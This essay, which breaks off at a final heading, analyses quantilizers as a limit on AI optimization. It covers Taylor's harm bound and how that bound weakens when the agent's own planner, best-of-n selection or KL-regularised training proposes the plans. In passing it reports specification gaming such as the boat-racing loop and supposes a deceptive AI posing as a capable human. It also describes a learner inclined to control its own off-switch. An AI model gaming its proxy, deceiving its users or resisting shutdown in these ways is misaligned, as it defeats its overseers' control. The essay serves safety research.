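# Quantilizer guarantees when the agent's own planner proposes the plans

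## What a quantilizer is and what its guarantee says

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that limits how hard the agent optimizes. The standard model of an ideal agent is a maximizer, which scores every available action and takes the one with the highest score. A quantilizer instead starts from a probability distribution over actions, such as those a human might take in the same position, and picks at random from the top-scoring part of that distribution. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in 2015 and developed it in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. The design's main attraction is a short theorem that bounds a quantilizer's expected harm at a fixed multiple of the expected harm from the starting distribution. The bound holds even if nobody can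 write down what counts as harm.

### The trouble with maximizing

An agent nearly always ranks its actions by a proxy utility, a function U that imperfectly represents what the designers want. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's 2016 work, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market but whose utility function has no term for causing a crash. Milder cases have already occurred in simulations and games. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several, including a boat-racing program that circled endlessly to hit the same boost and never finished the race, and simulated creatures, evolved for speed, that grew large legs and fell over.

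A proxy that is right most of the time need not lead to good actions most of the time, because a maximizer favors actions that the proxy overrates. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on one reason: if the objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

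*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A generator produces a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time, and a "hack" the remaining 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the generator's ordinary output, higher proxy scores go with higher quality on average. But the hack has the highest score, so a maximizer picks it every time and gets a true quality of 0.4, whereas sampling from the generator without maximizing gives an average of 0.743.

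Drawing more samples can gradually have the same effect. Best-of-n selection draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (2026) considers a proxy whose very highest-scoring samples have, on average, no better true quality than an ordinary sample. If true quality is bounded and best-of-n beats the ordinary average for some n, then some finite n is best, and the gain disappears entirely as n grows without limit.

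### The definition

Let γ be the base distribution, with γ(a) the probability of action a, and let q be a fraction between 0 and 1. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by U and takes them from the top until their combined probability under γ reaches q. It then draws its action from γ restricted to this top portion, so each action in the portion has probability γ(a)/q and every other action has probability zero. If the last action included pushes the total past q, it gets only the probability left over by the others.

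A 0.1-quantilizer takes a random action from the top 10% of γ. At q = 1 the agent reproduces γ, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero probability under γ. The percentages refer to probability under γ, not the number of actions. A million bizarre schemes that a human would almost never try may together make up only a small part of the top 1%, even if they all score very well.

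In the three-answer case, the choice of q matters a good deal:

| q | Chance of the hack | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the generator alone) | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Moderate selection removes the mediocre answer and makes the hack only slightly more likely. Stronger selection raises the proxy score by only 0.02 and cuts the true quality by more than half.

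Quantilizing is related to an older idea, satisficing, which means accepting any action that clears a threshold. A satisficer offers less protection than it seems to. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, which clears the threshold. Building a maximizer to do the job would often clear it too. A quantilizer can also choose such a plan, but only with a probability that depends on how rare the plan is under γ.

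### The bound and its proof

Let c(a) ≥ 0 measure the harm done by action a that the proxy utility misses. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows this function. The proof of the guarantee follows in two lines, where Q is the quantilizer's distribution and E denotes expected value.

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a.

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ γ(a)c(a)/q = E_γ[c]/q.

The first line follows from the definition. Actions inside the top portion have probability exactly γ(a)/q, actions below it have probability zero, and the action on the boundary has at most γ(a)/q because it gets only the remainder. The density ratio, which is how many times more probable an action is under the quantilizer than under γ, therefore never exceeds 1/q. The second line multiplies each probability by the action's cost and adds up the results, which preserves the inequality because no cost is negative. A 0.1-quantilizer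 therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

Suppose that γ leads to a disaster once in a million actions, and that q is 0.01. The cost c is 1 for a disastrous action and 0 for any other, so expected cost is the probability of disaster. The bound is then 100 × 1/1,000,000, or one in ten thousand. The quantilizer reaches that figure only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%. If disasters are spread evenly over the ranking, the probability stays at one in a million. A maximizer has no comparable protection, because it takes the top-scoring action with certainty even if that action is a disaster.

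When q is one in a million, the bound on the probability of disaster is 1, which is vacuous because no probability can exceed 1.

The result is appealing because it requires so little. The designers don't need to know the cost function or be able to recognize a harmful action. They also don't need to trust any particular action, since the top 1% may well contain terrible ones. They do need the expected cost of γ to be small enough to remain tolerable when multiplied by 1/q. A base distribution is called trusted if people have good reason to believe it meets this condition. Human actions are the usual candidate because people act all the time and seldom cause catastrophes, but it is hard to find a distribution that is safe and whose top 1% also solves the task.

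The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. If an agent makes two choices in a row and quantilizes each separately with q = 1/8, a pair of actions can become 64 times as probable as under γ. If the harm comes from the combination, the expected harm can also rise 64-fold. MIRI lists such repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. Quantilizing once over whole plans limits the multiplier to 8, which is a good reason to treat the theorem's "actions" as complete plans.

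### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also showed that the quantilizer earns the highest expected proxy utility of any agent whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of γ for every non-negative cost function.

The constraint amounts to capping the probability of each action a at γ(a)/q. If an agent gave some action a higher probability, it would break the limit under a cost function that is zero everywhere except at that action. The q-quantilizer maximizes expected utility under these caps. It gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, and it gives the remaining actions zero.

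This explains why a quantilizer chooses its action at random. An agent that always takes one particular action, such as the one at the 99th percentile, raises that action's probability from γ(a) to 1, which is an enormous multiplier if γ(a) is tiny. Carey points out that agents that maximize a weighted sum of reward and resemblance to human behavior have the same problem. They can also settle on a single action, and where actions form a continuum, their possible losses have no limit.

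A quantilizer also keeps the very top of the ranking, where one would expect to find the most extreme plans. Sampling only between the 90th and 99th percentiles would raise the multiplier from 10 to about 11, because that band holds only 9% of the probability, and it would lower the average score. The quantilizer is the right choice for a designer who knows nothing about where the harm is, though cutting off the top makes sense if the designer knows that the harm is concentrated there.

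The cap applies to each action separately, which also matters. A common alternative is to limit the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio between two distributions, taken under the first. This average can stay small even when one action becomes much more probable. For example, if an action's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred and the others are scaled down slightly to make room, the KL divergence is only about 0.08 (in natural logarithms), although that action has become 10,000 times as probable.

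### A worst-case reading

Taylor's second account of the quantilizer starts from uncertainty about the true utility, V. The designers know only that the expected absolute difference between V and the proxy, U, is at most some number k under the base distribution γ. They want the agent whose true utility is highest in the worst case consistent with that knowledge.

Suppose an adversary chooses V. The adversary gains nothing by setting V above U for any action, so V will be U minus some non-negative loss, whose average under γ can be at most k. To do the most damage, the adversary puts all of the loss on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor relative to γ. If that density ratio is t, the agent's expected loss is kt, so its guaranteed expected true utility is its expected proxy utility minus kt. For any given t, the quantilizer with q = 1/t has the highest expected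 proxy utility, by the argument about caps, so the agent with the best worst case is always a quantilizer.

This reading also gives a way to choose q. Suppose that k is 0.1, that plans drawn from γ score 5 on average, that the top 10% average 8 and that the top 1% average 9. Copying γ guarantees 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. A 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 8 − 1 = 7. A 0.01-quantilizer guarantees 9 − 10 = −1, which is worse than doing nothing if inaction counts as zero. Lowering q improves the guarantee only as long as the average proxy score rises faster than the worst-case loss.

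*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a more general version of this relationship. If the proxy's overestimate is bounded by a function of a policy's distance from a baseline, then the maximum distance an optimizer can move from that baseline limits the overestimate it can exploit. The paper leaves estimating that function for a real evaluator as a separate empirical problem. For a quantilizer, the function is k times the density ratio, so k is the only number to estimate.

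The guarantee also assumes that costs are never negative, so the proxy may overrate an action by any amount but must not underrate one. Carey showed that if V can exceed U by up to b, the guarantee weakens by a further b(1 − q)/q, which is 99b at q = 0.01. This is because the hidden good and hidden harm done by ordinary actions may nearly cancel out, and a quantilizer can drop the actions that do good while making the harmful ones more likely. If the hidden good has no limit, only exact imitation of γ (q = 1) has any guarantee.

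Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, with human players supplying the demonstrations: 901 runs of a car-on-a-hill problem, 3,835 of a hopping robot and 380 of video pinball. In all three, agents that maximized the proxy did well on it but badly on the true measure, and the quantilizers beat them on the true measure. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task of the three to which the theorem applies. This may be partly because Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best-scoring demonstrations and only approximated the distribution that the theorem is about.

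### Where the plans come from

The theorem takes γ as given and doesn't specify how an agent finds good plans in it. The direct method is to draw many samples from γ and choose among the best. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes a suitably conditioned generative model as the natural source of samples. If the base is human actions, that model would be an imitator, meaning it is trained to predict what a human would do. But it takes about 1/q draws on average to see one plan from the top fraction q. A hundred draws may be feasible, but on a hard enough problem, good plans may be so rare among human proposals that finding one would take a billion draws, which is too many to be practical.

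Capable agents get around this with a planner, the part of the agent that generates candidate plans. A planner may be an explicit search, like a chess program working through lines of play, or a network that has learned to produce promising plans directly. Either kind has a proposal distribution, π, which is the distribution of plans it generates. Optimization has already shaped π before any quantilizer uses it, because the search has thrown out low-scoring plans or training has made high-scoring ones more probable.

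An agent can still pick at random from the top 1% of its planner's proposals. The same algebra applies with π in place of γ, so expected cost is at most 100 times the expected cost of π. But the reason to believe γ had a small expected cost was that people's ordinary actions seldom end in catastrophe. That reason may not apply to plans a planner has already optimized, so it is unclear how much of the guarantee remains.

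## How the bound changes when a planner proposes the plans

With the planner's proposal distribution π in place of γ, the quantilizer's guarantee becomes

E_Q[c] ≤ E_π[c]/q.

When the agent's own planner proposes the plans, the quantilizer guarantee limits expected harm only relative to the expected harm of a plan drawn at random from the planner's proposals. If one in five of those proposals ends in disaster, the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is ten times that rate, or 200%, which gives no protection because no rate can exceed 100%.

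In MIRI's example, an agent meant to cure cancer could reduce cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. A quantilizer over human actions is unlikely to do this, because people would find the idea bizarre. Suppose people would propose it once in a million plans, while a planner searching for anything that lowers the cancer rate proposes it once in twenty. If the scheme scores in the top 10% of the planner's proposals, a 0.1-quantilizer picks it half the time. That is ten times its probability under the planner's distribution π, the most the theorem allows, but 500,000 times its probability under the human distribution γ.

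### The combined bound

To get back to a statement about human actions, one needs to know how far the planner has moved away from them. Let M be the largest density ratio between the two distributions, so that π(a) ≤ Mγ(a) for every plan a. Then

Q(a) ≤ π(a)/q ≤ Mγ(a)/q for every plan a,

E_Q[c] ≤ (M/q) E_γ[c].

The planner's factor and the quantilizer's factor multiply. The designers choose q, but they may have no idea what M is.

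M may be infinite, because π may give some probability to a plan that γ never produces. γ's expected cost doesn't depend on how harmful that plan is, so the plan could be catastrophic without changing the right-hand side. Carey proves more generally that if a strategy can take an action that never occurs in the human demonstrations, its worst case has no limit. The quantilizer might discard such a plan for scoring too low, but it would be unwise to count on that, because planners tend to propose unfamiliar plans for their high scores.

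The bound with multiplier M/q is also tight. If the plan that the planner favors most relative to γ lands in the top fraction q, the agent chooses it with M/q times its probability under γ. If all the harm is in that plan, the agent's expected harm equals the bound. With M = 10 and q = 0.1, the multiplier is 100, so the worst case is the same as for a quantilizer that samples directly from the top 1% of human plans.

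Taylor's optimality result implies that a planner with M = 1,000 followed by a 0.1-quantilizer can score no higher than a 0.0001-quantilizer over human plans with the same guarantee. The planner can be faster, though, since it may need only a few proposals, while direct sampling needs about 10,000 draws.

We can avoid M by measuring the planner's own expected cost and using the 1/q bound. But this loses much of the theorem's appeal, because someone now has to be able to recognize a harmful plan.

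### Best-of-n as a planner

The easiest planner to analyze is best-of-n selection from γ. It can output a plan a only if at least one of the n draws is a, which happens with probability at most nγ(a). So M is at most n.

An exact formula shows when M comes close to n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write F(a) for the probability that a single draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) for the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two plans tie, best-of-n proposes a with probability

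F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ.

Since F(a) − F⁻(a) = γ(a), this factors into γ(a) times a sum of n terms, each at most 1. For a rare plan near the top of the ranking, all n terms are close to 1, so the plan becomes almost n times as probable. For a plan near the bottom, the sum is close to zero.

The ratio can also stay far below n. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so its probability less than doubles for any n. In general, a plan with probability p cannot become more than 1/p times as probable. But each detailed plan is so improbable that this limit is rarely below n, so n is the figure to use.

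With n = 1,000 and q = 0.1, the planner produces many proposals, each the best of 1,000 draws from γ, and the quantilizer picks at random from the top 10% of them. The best of 1,000 draws falls below the u-quantile of γ with probability u¹⁰⁰⁰. The top 10% of proposals starts where this probability is 0.9, at u = 0.999895, so every final choice comes from the top 0.0105% of γ. These plans are between about 9,000 and 10,000 times as probable as they are under γ. The combination is nearly the same as quantilizing γ directly with q = 0.0001, and the bound is 10,000 times γ's expected cost.

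With q fixed at 0.1, the limit on the probability of disaster rises with n as follows:

| Draws per proposal (n) | Part of γ that final choices come from | Multiplier (n/q) | Limit if γ's disaster rate is 1 in 1,000,000 | Limit if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top 10% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 10 | top 1.05% | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 100 | top 0.105% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | top 0.0105% | 10,000 | 1% | vacuous |
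| 10,000 | top 0.00105% | 100,000 | 10% | vacuous |
| 100,000 | top 0.000105% | 1,000,000 | vacuous | vacuous |

As with any quantilizer, these bounds are upper limits, not forecasts. With n = 1,000 and a disaster rate of one in ten thousand, the bound is vacuous, and the actual risk depends on where the disastrous plans rank. If they occupy the very top of the ranking, the agent picks one about 95% of the time. If they all score below the top 0.0105%, the agent never picks one, and the extra selection has made it safer than a human.

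*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely fine. With best-of-n, the planner first draws thousands of small samples from the heap and keeps the best-looking apple from each. This makes picking the rotten apple more likely if it looks good and less likely if it looks bad. *Embedded Agency* also warns that the worst failures of a proxy, in which something actively exploits it, are especially hard to observe at low levels of optimization, because the system's own optimization produces such an adversary only once it is powerful enough. Good behavior from a planner at n = 10 is therefore limited evidence of how it will behave at n = 100,000.

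### Other sources of M

M can be large even if the agent does no search. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting a model of human text for the plan of a good and extremely capable person. If a fraction p of the plans in γ come from such people, conditioning on this makes no plan more than 1/p times as probable, so M is at most 1/p. Asking for the work of the best specialist in ten thousand can therefore raise M to 10,000 before any quantilizing begins. This bound assumes that the model conditions correctly. The post raises the concern that it might not, and that a request for unusual ability could instead produce a plan from something non-human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a capable person.

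For a trained planner, the calculation depends on the training method. A common method starts from a reference model and rewards high-scoring outputs, with a penalty of strength β for KL divergence from the reference. In the ideal result of this training, given by Beirami and colleagues, each output's probability is proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward. If the reference is γ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then M is at most e^(1/β). This limit is about 22,000 when β = 0.1 and about 485 million when β = 0.05, because halving β squares the limit. Real training only approximates the ideal result, so these limits are not guaranteed to hold for an actual network.

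Developers also train networks to reproduce the output of best-of-n, so that one draw replaces n draws. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta used best-of-n outputs to further train its Llama 2 language models. A perfect copy would still have M of at most n, though further rounds of selection would multiply the factor again. An imperfect copy has no such limit, because its mistakes may include plans that the original would almost never produce.

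### A planner that returns one plan

Many planners return only the best plan they have found, a*. Then π(a*) = 1, so the top q fraction of π consists of a* for every value of q. The agent therefore carries out a*, and the expected cost is c(a*).

The theorem still holds here, but it guarantees only that c(a*) is at most c(a*)/q. Comparing with γ is a little more informative. The density ratio is 1/γ(a*), and the quantilizer cannot raise it further because the plan's probability is already 1. Suppose human actions lead to disaster once in a million times. For the bound on disaster to be 1% or lower, people would have to propose exactly this plan at least once in ten thousand attempts. That might be true of a chess move or a choice between two suppliers, but it is hardly ever true of a detailed plan for a difficult project. If people would propose the plan only once in a billion attempts, the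 bound on the probability of disaster is 1,000, which excludes nothing because a probability is never above 1.

*When to use quantilization*, a 2019 forum post by Carey, extends the point to many methods that mix imitation with optimization, including those that alternate between the two, because these methods can also settle on one fixed action.

Asking the planner for a longer list helps little if the plans are all versions of the same scheme, because the quantilizer's random choice then affects only the details. Variety has to come from the planner itself, for example from random starting points that lead different runs to different schemes. In that case π is the distribution over everything the planner might have returned, and M may be much smaller than the ratio for any single run's top plan.

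### Counting selection in bits

Taking base-2 logarithms turns the product M/q into a sum, measured in bits. Each bit of selection can at most double a plan's probability. The planner contributes log₂ M bits and the quantilizer contributes log₂(1/q). For best-of-1,000 followed by a 0.1-quantilizer, the total is 10.0 + 3.3 = 13.3 bits.

The safety of γ can also be measured in bits. A disaster rate of one in a million corresponds to 19.9 bits, and in the worst case each bit of selection removes one. After 13.3 bits of selection, 6.6 remain, which corresponds to the 1% in the table. A disaster rate of one in ten thousand corresponds to only 13.3 bits, so the same amount of selection would leave none in the worst case.

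*Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a quantilizer gets few bits of selection from sampling, since a billion draws yield only about 30. An agent that relies on sampling will usually run out of computing power before it has selected very hard, which gives it some protection. A planner removes that protection. If its search finds a plan that people would come up with once in a billion billion attempts, the search has supplied about 60 bits, and tightening q from 0.1 to 0.01 only raises the total from roughly 63 to 67. A commenter on the post argues that this statistical trade-off matters less than whether the distribution was safe to begin with, which seems right for an agent with a strong planner.

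Researchers usually report the distance between two models as a KL divergence, which is an average rather than a maximum. For best-of-n the difference is small. Many papers have given the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is only an upper bound, though a close one when individual outputs are very rare. At n = 1,000 it is 8.5 bits, compared with 10.0 for the maximum. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the Rényi divergences, a family of measures between the average and the maximum that give more weight to the largest ratios as a parameter called the order increases. Its bound for best-of-n starts at the KL expression and approaches log n as the order grows. In a trained planner, the average and the maximum need not be this close, so a small measured KL divergence does not show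 that M is small.

Counting in bits also suggests an objection to quantilizers in general, that they are just maximizers limited to short outputs. Suppose the base distribution consists of random bit strings, each encoding a strategy. The best strategy that fits into b bits turns up about once in 2ᵇ strings, so a quantilizer with q slightly below 1/2ᵇ performs at least as well as a maximizer restricted to b bits. Conversely, in a long list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in 2ᵇ belongs to the top fraction 1/2ᵇ. The first of these appears at around position 2ᵇ, which takes about b bits to write down. A maximizer with b bits of output, plus a fixed overhead, can therefore specify a strategy as good as the quantilizer's. If this argument holds, quantilizing is only another form of an older safety idea, restricting what an AI can output.

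The equivalence seems sound, but it leaves out which options the bits select from. If a humanoid robot has to make coffee and the base distribution is random motor commands, almost every draw leaves it twitching on the floor. q then has to be so small for the robot to succeed that the bound is useless. If the base distribution is instead people steering the robot with a joystick, and they succeed about half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer will do better than they do with only two bits of selection. A maximizer limited to two bits could only pick the best of four human attempts, and no attempt would become more than four times as probable. When the same two bits are applied to a planner's proposals, they select from four plans that may each have taken 60 bits of search to find.

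### Plans built step by step

The calculations so far treat a plan as a single choice, but planners usually build plans in pieces. A chess program chooses one move at a time, and a language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. If the planner can make each step up to t times as probable as it would be for a person in the same position, it can make a sequence of T steps up to t^T times as probable.

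Taylor's two-game example shows where the factors of 64 and 8 for an ordinary quantilizer come from. In each game the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base distribution is uniform. An agent that quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8 always names two numbers between 0.875 and 1. An agent that quantilizes over pairs of numbers picks at random from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. Suppose all the harm comes from pairs in which both numbers exceed 0.875, which make up 1/64 of the base distribution. The first agent picks such a pair every time, which is 64 times as often as the base distribution does. The second picks one an eighth of the time, which is 8 times as often as the base distribution does.

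Choosing separately earns more on average (1.875 against 1.667), but it uses six bits of selection instead of three. An agent could choose separately and keep the overall factor at 8 by using a larger q of about 0.35 in each game. It would then average 1.646, slightly less than the agent that chooses over pairs.

As the number of steps grows, each step must discard fewer options to keep the same overall limit. A commenter in the 2023 forum discussion *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* points out that chaining 100 actions at the 99th percentile is different from picking a 99th-percentile policy, and that chaining them loses the usual guarantee. If each of the 100 steps samples from the top 1%, the limit on the multiplier is 100 to the power 100. To keep it at 100 for the whole sequence, each step would have to use q = 0.955, which means discarding only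 the worst 4.5% of options. The commenter does not think this makes such agents useless, since curing cancer requires leaving ordinary human behavior anyway, and moderation at each step might have benefits that nobody yet understands well. Such benefits may exist, but they would need a separate argument.

Compounding is not a problem if the harms from separate steps simply add up. Each step then has at most 1/q times its expected harm under the base distribution, so the total is also at most 1/q times the total under the base distribution, however many steps there are. The harms roughly add up for a delivery robot that might scratch a door frame on each trip. They don't in Taylor's stock-trading example, where an AI decides every minute whether to buy or sell one Google share and the base distribution is a coin flip. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and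 after a million entries it runs the file as a program. If the trades spell out the code of a hostile AI, the computer will run that AI. The coin would have produced each trade half the time, so adding up the harm step by step gives a bound of twice the expected harm of coin flipping. Yet if the code is 500,000 bits long, coin flips would spell it out with a probability of one in 2 to the power 500,000.

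Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade independently would not lead to this outcome, since nothing would push the choices toward that particular pattern. But a planner that scores whole sequences by their results looks for combinations of trades with a large joint effect. If the hostile program raised the proxy score, a strong enough search could find it.

Quantilizing once over complete plans keeps the quantilizer's own factor at 1/q, but it cannot undo selection inside the planner. Beirami and colleagues discuss a version of best-of-n that picks the best continuation for each block of text in turn. It generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence to ordinary best-of-n, with an n about ten times smaller. But the limit on its density ratio is n raised to the number of blocks. A planner that keeps the best of ten options at each of six steps can have an M of a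 million, while one that draws ten complete plans and keeps the best has an M of at most ten.

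## Keep the base distribution human and accept the cost

A designer can avoid the planner's factor M by taking the base distribution from human behavior instead of from the planner. The agent may still use all its intelligence to score plans, but it scores only plans drawn from that distribution. M is then 1, and the original multiplier of 1/q applies.

The best argument for this rule is that the guarantee holds whatever utility function ranks the plans, because each plan's probability is always capped at γ(a)/q. Even if an adversary wrote the scores, disasters would be at most 1/q times as likely as when people act alone. Making the scorer smarter therefore can't weaken the guarantee, though a smarter planner may well raise M. Evidence of safety is also easier to get, because people have long experience of what human actions lead to. To find out how harmful a new planner's proposals are,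 researchers would have to study that planner, and study it again after every upgrade.

### Doing no worse than the user

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has a detailed version of this position. The base distribution is the policy of the agent's user, meaning the probabilities with which the user would take each action when working alone. The main danger is corruption, in which something manipulates the user into entering false information or tampers with the input channel. If the user's policy leads to corruption with probability ε and the agent quantilizes with fraction φ, the probability of corruption under the agent's policy is at most ε/φ. This is the usual bound with φ in place of q.

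Kosoy treats quantilizing as one way to satisfy a wider constraint, the Hippocratic principle. An AI obeys the principle if, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, it doesn't make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone. A user with such an AI could run it or keep thinking about better designs. Thinking further is one way of handling things alone, so running the AI is at least as good.

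In the protocol Kosoy proposed, the user works on a hard task and regularly reports a timeline, which gives the chances of success and failure by each future date, assuming no further help. The AI learns what the user tends to do and which actions the user later reports as having improved the outlook. It then quantilizes over the user's policy for a short period, ranking courses of action by the chance of success that the user will report at the end of the period, and repeats the process.

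Steven Byrnes gives a numerical example of the protocol in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. A user is 99% confident of not making an irreversible mistake in the next hour. If that confidence is well calibrated, the user's own policy leads to such a mistake at most 1% of the time. The AI draws five samples from its model of the user's next hour and takes the one with the best predicted report. This raises the chance of the mistake to at most 5%, but in the remaining cases the AI has probably done better than the user would have. If the user had a 30% chance of eventual success, the AI has to raise it to about 31.6% in those remaining cases to break even, because 95% of 31.6% is 30%. The AI can do this calculation in advance and leave the user in control when the gain is too small.

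The periods are short because the AI is most useful on tasks where the user would probably fail. Suppose a user left alone for a year would succeed 1% of the time, and would become corrupted and falsely report success 4% of the time. If the AI selected whole years by reported success, four out of five of its choices would be corrupted. But the same user may be very unlikely to become corrupted in the next hour, so an improved report at the end of the hour is probably genuine.

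A participant in the forum discussion objected that repeating the process might multiply the factors, as happens when an agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately. Kosoy answered that the AI never steers toward a distant goal of its own in small steps. Each step aims only at the user's evaluation at the end of that step, so the risk of each step has to be justified to a user who is still very probably uncorrupted. The answer works, but it depends heavily on the user's estimates, as the objector pointed out. If the user's true risk in the coming hour is 10% and not 1%, the limit rises from 5% to 50%.

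Kosoy agrees that staying near the user's policy limits the AI, and calls this "the price of safety." In chess, such an AI would repeatedly find a short line of play leading to a position that the user rates highly but could reach alone only by luck. It would play much better than the user but worse than an unrestricted engine. Kosoy uses quantilizing only to show that an AI can obey the constraint and still outperform the user. The AI is actually instructed to maximize expected utility subject to the constraint, and it may find better strategies than quantilizing, for example by assuming that the user is roughly rational.

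### Planning within human limits

A human base distribution doesn't rule out planning. Kosoy has extended quantilizing to finite Markov decision processes, which are models with a limited number of states where the agent's action sets the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a known reward and an unknown, non-negative penalty. The designers know only that the average penalty under the human policy is at most some number η. The best policy in the worst case is the one that maximizes

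average reward − η × (largest density ratio),

where the density ratio compares the share of time the agent spends in a state with the share a human would spend there, and later moments may count for less.

Suppose η is 0.05, and one state has reward 1 while all others have reward 0. If the human spends 10% of the time in the good state, an agent that stays there permanently raises that share tenfold and scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The human policy scores 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the agent gains by deviating from it. If the human spends only 1% of the time there, staying permanently scores 1 − 5 = −4, and the agent does best by copying the human.

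Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proved that an algorithm can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, so the computation grows only moderately with the size of the model. The human limits are part of the problem the agent solves, so its search doesn't need to be restricted. The factors also don't multiply over time, because the penalties attach to states and add up. But this works only if the states record everything that matters. In Taylor's example of stock trades that spell out a hostile program, each state would have to record all million trades, and there are 2^1,000,000 possible records.

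Restricting the agent's output to what a human might produce also doesn't restrict what happens inside the model that ranks the plans. Byrnes doubts that a model could predict where a user's ideas lead better than the user can, unless the model were itself a goal-directed agent. For example, if the user is about to write down a new idea about AI safety, the model must already have had that idea and worked through its consequences. Byrnes expects that this takes a learner that pursues useful thoughts much as a game-playing program pursues points, and that such a learner would by default see an advantage in controlling its own off-switch. Kosoy holds that any reasonable learning algorithm has a limit on how far it falls short of ideal performance, and that safety follows from accurate predictions. Byrnes replies that nobody will prove such limits for the algorithms that matter without first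 dealing with their internal goals.

A hostile ranking alone wouldn't break the quantilizer's bound, but the bound could fail if the model misrepresented what the user would do or acted through a channel other than its official output. Kosoy suggests closing off such channels by running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it but is very slow.

### How much capability the rule costs

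Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the main problem with quantilizers was finding a safe distribution whose top 1% also solves the task.

The two requirements conflict because the cap applies to good plans as well as bad ones. If people succeed at a task with probability p, a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most p/q, even if the proxy puts every successful plan at the top. To succeed half the time, it needs a q no larger than 2p. If people cause a disaster with probability d, the limit on the quantilizer's disaster rate is then d/(2p). With d at one in a million, this gives:

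| Chance that a person succeeds (p) | Largest q that allows 50% success | Limit on the probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00002 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.0000002 | vacuous |

So the guarantee depends on how often people cause disasters relative to how often they succeed. It is strong for tasks that people sometimes manage, and it disappears for tasks where they cause disasters more often than they succeed.

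Adam Jermyn argues that power and danger rise together when quantilizing over a model of human text. A model that returns one ordinary human plan is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are rare in the base distribution. Lowering q can make both more likely. As q falls, the model might first produce the work of a biologist on the best day of their life, and then that of a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist. Jermyn concludes that quantilizers don't make generative models much more useful for alignment. A commenter replied that quantilizers are instead meant to be safer than agents that don't use a generative model at all, on tasks that need only light filtering.

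The table supports both of them, since a quantilizer is very useful in the first two rows and almost useless in the last two. Jermyn's trade-off holds more firmly for the guarantee than for the actual danger. Lowering q always raises the limit, but it makes disasters more common only if disastrous plans score well.

A human base distribution can make a quantilizer fail even at tasks that people find easy. Taylor's *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a human and an AI who can both easily solve Sudoku puzzles, though the AI can't solve them the way a human would. The AI learns a distribution over ways of filling in the grid that imitates the human as well as it can, but its imitations usually fail to solve the puzzle because it can't reproduce the human's method. If one imitation in a million is correct, a 0.01-quantilizer over them solves the puzzle in at most one attempt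 in ten thousand.

Taylor considers relaxing the quantilizer's strict cap by using other Rényi divergences, the family that includes the maximum density ratio. The AI could then solve the puzzle, but we would have little assurance that it did so in a human way, because it could make some solutions far more probable than they are under the imitation. The difficulty comes entirely from the imitation, because a quantilizer that could sample from the actual human would have no trouble.

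### Whether an imitator can stand in for the human

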